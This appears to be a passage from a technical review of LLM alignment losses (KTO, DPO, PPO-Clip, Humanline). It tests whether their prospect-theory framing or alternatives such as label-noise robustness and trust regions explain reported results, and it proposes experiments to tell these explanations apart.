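The definition starts from the implicit reward $r(x,y)$, which may include a positive factor such as β. It then subtracts a reference point, the average reward over some distribution $Q$ of answers to the prompt. A value function $v$ turns the difference into human value. This function must never decrease, and it must be concave for gains. A loss is human-aware if we can write it as

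$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[r(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C$$

where each $a_{x,y}$ is −1 or +1 and $C$ depends only on the data. Training raises the value of answers with $a = -1$ and lowers the value of answers with $a = +1$. KTO with equal weights fits this form. Its good answers have $a = -1$, its bad answers have $a = +1$, $Q$ is the policy, and $v(z)$ is $\sigma(\beta z)$.

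The definition is loose enough to include a straight line, and even a constant, which would not train the model at all. It doesn't require loss aversion, and it doesn't require the curve to be convex for losses, because some people avoid risk among losses as well as gains.

The proof that DPO qualifies takes one step. Let $v$ be $\log\sigma$, which rises everywhere and is concave everywhere. Set $a$ to −1 for the preferred answer, and let $Q$ put all its probability on the rejected answer. The reference point is then the rejected answer's reward, and the formula becomes

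$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l\big)$$

which is the DPO loss. This works if each prompt has one pair. If a prompt has three answers, DPO may compare A with B in one pair and with C in another, so A's reference point changes from pair to pair. In the definition, $Q$ depends only on the prompt.

The construction for PPO-Clip, the standard form of PPO, is looser. PPO-Clip works token by token. Let $q$ be a token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under an earlier version of the policy. Let $A$ be the token's advantage, meaning how much more reward it should bring than the policy's average choice at that point. PPO-Clip maximises

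$$\min\big(qA,\; \mathrm{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2 and an advantage of 2, a ratio of 1.1 scores 2.2, and any ratio of 1.2 or more scores 2.4. This ceiling makes the curve concave for gains. The advantage already has the policy's average subtracted from it, and that average serves as the reference point.

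But the definition requires the reward to be a log-ratio of two models, and PPO's reward is not. The proof therefore assumes a pair of "implied" distributions whose log-ratio equals PPO's reward. Such distributions exist, but they are not unique or the models in training. PPO-Clip also has no single value function, because the ceiling depends on the advantage. For example, a product $qA$ of 2.2 scores 2.2 when the advantage is 2 but only 1.2 when the advantage is 1. The proof therefore shows that PPO-Clip resembles the losses that meet the definition more than it shows that PPO-Clip meets the definition itself.

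### Do human-aware losses train better models?

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two losses that qualify with two that don't, using the seven Pythia and Llama models on which they later tested KTO. The qualifying losses were DPO and an offline version of PPO, which trains on a fixed dataset and gives every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1.

The others were conditional SFT and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC). Conditional SFT marks each training example "good" or "bad" and teaches the model to imitate both kinds of answer. The model is then given the "good" marker when it answers users. SLiC pushes the preferred answer's log-probability above the rejected one's by a fixed margin, and adds an ordinary SFT term.

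Neither of these losses subtracts the reference model's log-probability. To rewrite one as a reward minus a reference point, we would have to set the reference point to the negative of the reference model's log-probability of the answer. For the wine-stain prompt, the reference point would be 45 for the cold-water answer and 50 for the hot-iron answer. The definition allows only one reference point per prompt, so neither loss meets it. The same rule would exclude DPO on prompts with several pairs.

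As in the later KTO tests, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the SFT examples. The qualifying losses did at least as well as the others at every model size, but the differences were significant only for the two Llama models with 13 billion parameters or more. Only those two models won at least half of their comparisons, and only when trained with DPO or offline PPO. Offline PPO matched DPO on every model except the largest.

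Comparing four methods can't show that being "human-aware" is what made two of them better. Even if the label meant nothing, the two qualifying methods would take the top two places one time in six. The two groups also differ in other ways, since both winners use a reference model and both losers include an imitation term. If SLiC applied its margin to implicit rewards, its margin term would qualify too, because its curve rises to a limit and then stays flat. Tuning may have differed as well. The researchers made several changes to stabilise PPO, including a much wider clipping range, but for SLiC they describe only a shortcut that saves time.

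Later results weaken the case further. ORPO and SimPO have no reference model, so the argument against counting SLiC as human-aware applies to them too. Yet both scored slightly higher than DPO on AlpacaEval with Llama 8B in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned comparison. In the Zephyr ablations, KTO with its reference point fixed at zero beat the log-sigmoid and straight-line variants on GSM8K and BBH, although Ethayarajh and colleagues count only the latter two as human-aware. Excluding the fixed-zero variant is itself doubtful, because $Q$ can be any distribution. In the two-answer example with rewards of 0.59 and −1.61, a $Q$ of 0.73 and 0.27 gives a reference point of about zero.

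Another experiment kept KTO's curve and reference point but removed the bad answers, so the model trained on the same data as in SFT. The average score over six benchmarks was 31.1 with β at 0.1 and 29.6 with β at 0.01, compared with 29.7 for SFT. The entire gain at the higher β came from GSM8K. A human-like curve therefore adds little by itself, and most of KTO's advantage over SFT seems to come from learning from bad answers.

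### Does KTO's loss resemble human judgement?

KTO's default curve has no loss aversion, although DPO's does. This table shows how many times more a loss counts than a gain of the same size, after scaling by β:

| Distance from the reference point | Tversky and Kahneman's median curve | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.63 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 4.93 | 1 |

KTO is named after Kahneman and Tversky, but it is the only one of the three loss functions that lacks loss aversion, their best-known finding. Its weights don't add loss aversion, because they depend on whether an answer is labelled good or bad and usually favour good answers.

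People may not share a single degree of loss aversion. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) measured people's attitudes to gains and losses before running experiments on work and on exchanging goods. Attitudes varied widely, which counts against universal loss aversion. However, people with different attitudes responded differently, in ways that fit a reference point based on expectations. The reference point therefore has better support than any fixed weight on losses.

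The outcomes also differ, because a gambler receives dollars, while the log-ratio of a model's answer is not something its reader receives. If training raises the reward of the cold-water answer from 0 to 12 nats, the policy becomes about 160,000 times as likely to give that answer, but a user who reads it sees the same words. The implicit reward starts at zero for every answer, good or bad, and matches the true reward only at the best policy, up to a constant for each prompt.

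KTO also reverses the value curve for bad answers, so their value rises as the policy makes them less probable. This makes sense if the aim is to sort answers into two groups, but it is harder to interpret as a description of what someone feels when reading a bad answer.

Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for money "is almost certainly different" from the one for text. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) provides the closest measurement so far, using 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. A language model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers estimated how much each point was worth to voters, holding style and model constant.

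Raising an answer's score from 1 to 3 added 1.6 units of value, while raising it from 7 to 9 added only 0.16. An average voter would choose an answer scored 7 over one scored 3 about 73% of the time, but a perfect answer over one scored 7 only 57% of the time. The value curve is steepest for bad answers, so it looks more like DPO's log-sigmoid than KTO's S-shaped curve. Yet the log-sigmoid variant of KTO did badly, when it should have done well if matching human value were what mattered.

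This evidence is indirect. The spacing of the accuracy scores is arbitrary, and a different spacing would change the curve's shape. Fradkin and colleagues also did not estimate a reference point, so they can't say which answers voters experienced as gains or losses.

### Do people judge answers against a moving standard?

There is direct evidence that people's standards for model answers change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Voters could choose either answer, declare a tie or say both were bad. The last option resembles a thumbs-down, since the voter judges both answers against a standard.

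| What the researchers followed | Change per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "Both are bad" votes on the same pair of models | +1.71 |
| The same, within individual voters | +1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair | +2.30 |
| First votes, by date of arrival | +1.25 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes, 2024 only | 0.00 |

Among the fourteen pairs of models that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose for every pair. Harder prompts don't seem to explain this, because the share also rose on easy English prompts. The models on the site improved so much that the average model in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model from May 2023. Yet about 20% of all votes were "both are bad" in both months.

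These results support KTO's general idea that people judge single answers against a reference point, but not its particular reference point, $z_0$. The human standard rose over months as models improved, whereas $z_0$ moves within one training run as the policy's probabilities change. Ethayarajh and colleagues defended their biased estimate of $z_0$ by arguing that people overweight answers they have judged recently. But Chen and colleagues found that seeing stronger models in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next.

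The reference point $z_0$ also doesn't correct for the change in standards. A person may give a thumbs-down in 2024 to an answer they would have accepted in 2023, and KTO simply receives a different label. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using votes on other unchanged models from the same month, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Comparisons between two answers didn't need this correction in 2024, which is an argument for collecting pairs. The study can't show whether voters raised their threshold or examined answers more closely, since either would produce more "both are bad" votes.

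Judgements also depend on things that a text-based reward can't represent. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compared answers that appeared on screen gradually with stored answers that appeared all at once. The stored answers won 22% of 474 decisive votes. They received 62% fewer thumbs-up and 86% more thumbs-down than fresh answers from the same model to the same prompt. Even when the text was identical, answers shown all at once did worse.

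### Humanline and distorted probabilities

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, add the part of prospect theory that KTO leaves out, its account of how people weigh probabilities. People tend to give rare, extreme outcomes too much weight and ordinary ones too little. Prospect theory describes this with a function that distorts cumulative probabilities:

$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^\gamma}{\big(a^\gamma + (1-a)^\gamma\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

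For a gain, $a$ is the chance of doing at least that well. The weight on the gain is $\Omega$ for that chance minus $\Omega$ for the chance of doing strictly better. If γ is 1, nothing changes. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for gains was 0.61. Take a gamble with a 60% chance of winning 50 dollars, a 20% chance of winning 100 and a 20% chance of losing 100:

| Gain | Probability | Chance of at least this much | Distorted chance | Weight |
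|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 100 dollars | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The larger prize gets more weight than its probability and the smaller one gets much less.

Liu and colleagues use this to explain why online training, which samples new answers from the policy, usually beats offline training on a fixed dataset. They argue that a model should learn from answers in the proportions in which people expect it to produce them. The policy's own answers come closer to those proportions than answers from a better or worse model do. They prove that if the training distribution $Q$ is close to the perceived distribution $\omega$, the two give similar human utility:

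$$|u_\omega - u_Q| \le \max|v|\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega \,\|\, Q)}$$

If value stays between -1 and 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the utilities differ by at most 0.2. The bound doesn't show that a distant distribution is harmful, and it doesn't apply to DPO, because DPO's log-sigmoid curve has no lower limit. Measuring how people perceive a model's range of answers is impractical because there are so many possible answers, so the researchers assumed that the distortion has the same shape as it does for money.

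They next claim that the clipping in PPO and GRPO already imitates this distortion. They start from rejection sampling, which draws tokens from one distribution and discards some at random so that the rest resemble a sample from another. In their version, training ignores a token if its probability ratio is below $M \times B$, where $M$ is an upper bound on the ratio and $B$ is a random number from a beta distribution. A similar rule removes tokens whose ratio is too high. As the randomness shrinks to zero, both thresholds become fixed numbers and the rule ignores every token outside a fixed range, which matches the clipped part of the PPO and GRPO losses.

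The mathematics holds, but the link to psychology is lost as the threshold becomes fixed. In the version derived from human perception, the first parameter of the beta distribution is γ, which lies between 0 and 1, and the second is 1. When $M$ is 10, we can get a nearly fixed threshold of 0.8 with parameters of 800 and 9,200, which make the threshold vary by only about 0.03. These parameters no longer describe anyone's perception of probability. The theorem shows that clipping belongs to a broad family of random filters, which also includes a human-like filter.

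### What Humanline changes in training

Humanline makes two changes to DPO, KTO or GRPO. The first is that every $k$ steps, after computing the loss but before updating the policy, the program copies the policy's weights into the reference model. When $k$ is 1, the reference model is always one update behind the policy, so rewards measure only recent changes instead of all changes since training began.

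The second change clips each token's probability ratio before it enters the loss, to a range that need not be symmetric around 1. Liu and colleagues used 0.22 to 4.48, which is −1.5 to 1.5 nats on a log scale.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, with a reward model to rank the answers. These are AlpacaEval win rates corrected for length, with GPT-4.1 as judge:

| Loss | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online | Online with Humanline |
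|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |

Online training gave 1.3 to 1.6 times the win rate of offline training, and Humanline closed the gap without new answers. For GRPO, it did so in less than a sixth of the time. The GRPO baseline is weaker than usual because the researchers used groups of only two answers to keep the amount of data equal.

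For KTO, the result depends heavily on the correction for length. Without the correction, the win rate was 14.1 offline, 14.7 with Humanline and 19.5 online. Humanline made KTO's answers about 15% shorter. The Humanline run also used a gradient limit four times as high as that of ordinary offline KTO, so the runs differed by more than the two changes.

The data has to suit the model as well. The offline answers above came from an untrained copy of the same Llama model, although answers from Gemma2-9B worked about as well. The larger Gemma2-27B scored 67.5 when trained with Humanline DPO on Gemma2-9B's answers, but only 56.3 when trained on the Llama model's, compared with 66.5 for online DPO. A DPO model trained on the quarter of answers to which it initially gave the lowest probability also did significantly worse than those trained on the rest.

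Ablations showed that updating the reference model mattered most. Without updates, performance was no better than ordinary offline training, but updating alone did not match online training. Updating every four steps worked as well as updating every step on this task, and less frequent updates did worse. The exact clipping range made little difference. A version with random thresholds, which is closer to the psychological theory, did no better than fixed clipping and was less stable.

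For mathematics, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse when it sampled new solutions every 64 steps instead of every step, even with the same total amount of data. Humanline GRPO sampled every 64 steps and still matched fully online GRPO. After 1,600 steps, both solved 59.3% of the MATH500 test problems, plus or minus about two percentage points. But updating the reference model at every step made training collapse, so the researchers had to update it every 12 to 24 steps.

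Human perception has no obvious role here, since a program checks the answers. Liu and colleagues suggest it may still matter because the reasoning is in human language. They also acknowledge that matching online training is a pattern in their experiments rather than a guarantee, and that prospect theory may not extend from money to generated text.

### Explanations that need no psychology

BCO derives a loss much like KTO's by treating the policy as a classifier of good and bad answers. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy improves on its reference model if its implicit rewards rank the answers correctly. Many ordinary classification losses achieve this, given enough data on every pair of answers. On this account, a loss has to get the order right, but its exact curve may not matter and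 doesn't need to match how people feel about gains.

Classification theory also offers a reason to prefer KTO's curve when labels are noisy. Write $z$ for the score that a loss $\ell$ should make large, and suppose a share $e$ of the labels is flipped at random. If $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ always equals the same constant $K$, the average loss is

$$(1-e)\,\ell(z) + e\,\ell(-z) = (1-2e)\,\ell(z) + eK$$

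As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the noise only shrinks the loss and adds a constant, so the best policy stays the same. Losses with this property are called symmetric. KTO's loss is symmetric because its values at $z$ and $-z$ always sum to the same number, $[1-\sigma(z)] + [1-\sigma(-z)] = 1$. The log-sigmoid loss is not symmetric, because its values at $z$ and $-z$ sum to 1.39 when $z = 0$ and 4.04 when $z = 4$.

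Label noise is common enough for this to matter. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of them. If each judgement had the same independent chance of error, that chance would be about 20%. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when experimenters swapped their recorded preferences.

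Real errors are partly systematic, though. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two datasets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The proof by Nishimori and colleagues covers noise that affects one label more than the other, but it relies on swapping the two answers in a pair, which is impossible with KTO's single answers. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) offers a partial substitute, showing that symmetric losses help with corrupted labels when the goal is to minimise the balanced error rate, which counts both classes equally. KTO's recommended weights come close to that balance.

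This theory also fits KTO's ablations. The straight-line variant has the same form as the "unhinged" loss in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015), which is symmetric and so withstands random noise. But it has no lower limit, which caused problems in the 2019 experiments, and in KTO it led to the collapse on BBH. The log-sigmoid variant has a lower limit but is not symmetric, and it scored within 2.5 points of DPO on all six benchmarks. KTO's lead over DPO on Zephyr may therefore come mostly from its curve, and the curve's resistance to noise could explain that lead as well as its resemblance to human value could.

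The two explanations overlap in the definition of a human-aware loss. If one curve $v$ serves both labels, flipping a label only switches $a$ between −1 and +1. Flipping each label at random with probability $e$ then multiplies the average by $1-2e$, whatever the curve's shape. A loss-averse curve would withstand random noise as well as KTO's, provided its extra weight depended on gains and losses instead of labels. DPO lacks this protection because a flipped comparison swaps the answer with its reference point.

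Trust regions are a simpler explanation of why Humanline and PPO work. A trust region limits how far the policy can move from a recent version of itself, so that one bad update can't ruin it. PPO's designers introduced clipping for this kind of stability. Humanline's clipping has a similar effect, and its moving reference model lets the policy change a lot over many small steps. Trust regions would also explain why Humanline works for mathematics.

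Liu and colleagues tested one alternative of this type, which updates the reference model after the policy's update instead of before it. It did much worse, but it also updated the reference model far less often, at an interval reported as 1,024 steps. One pass through 10,000 pairs in batches of 32 takes about 313 steps, so the interval may have been 1,024 examples. Either way, the methods differed in both the timing and the frequency of updates, and the result doesn't rule out trust regions in general.

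### An experiment to separate the explanations

A first test could train two models with KTO and change only the curve. One would count losses 2.25 times as much as gains, and the other would count gains 2.25 times as much as losses. In both, the extra weight would depend on the reward's position relative to the reference point, and the same curve would serve both labels, so random noise would affect them equally. Further runs could flip a known share of labels, or stop each model at the same KL divergence from its starting point. The explanations predict different results:

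| Change | Human-like value | Resistance to noise | Limited movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overweight losses instead of gains | People prefer the model; automatic tests show little difference | No difference | No difference at equal divergence |
| Flip more labels | No particular change in KTO's lead over the log-sigmoid curve | The lead grows | No particular change |
| Compare KTO and the log-sigmoid curve at equal divergence | The lead remains | The lead remains | The lead mostly disappears |

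Each curve would need its own search over learning rates and β, and several random seeds, since those choices have changed results by as much as the choice of loss. The evaluation should include human judgments as well as automatic tests, because the psychological explanation is about what people value.

Differences between people allow a stricter test. Researchers could measure each participant's loss aversion with text instead of money, for example by raising or lowering their expectations before they rate the same answers. They could then train models with different weights on losses and test whether participants prefer the model whose weight is closest to their own loss aversion. They could also train the random-threshold version of Humanline with γ below 1, as in most people, and with γ above 1, which reverses the usual distortion of probability. If both settings worked equally well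 while ignoring the same share of tokens, human perception of probability would not explain Humanline's success.
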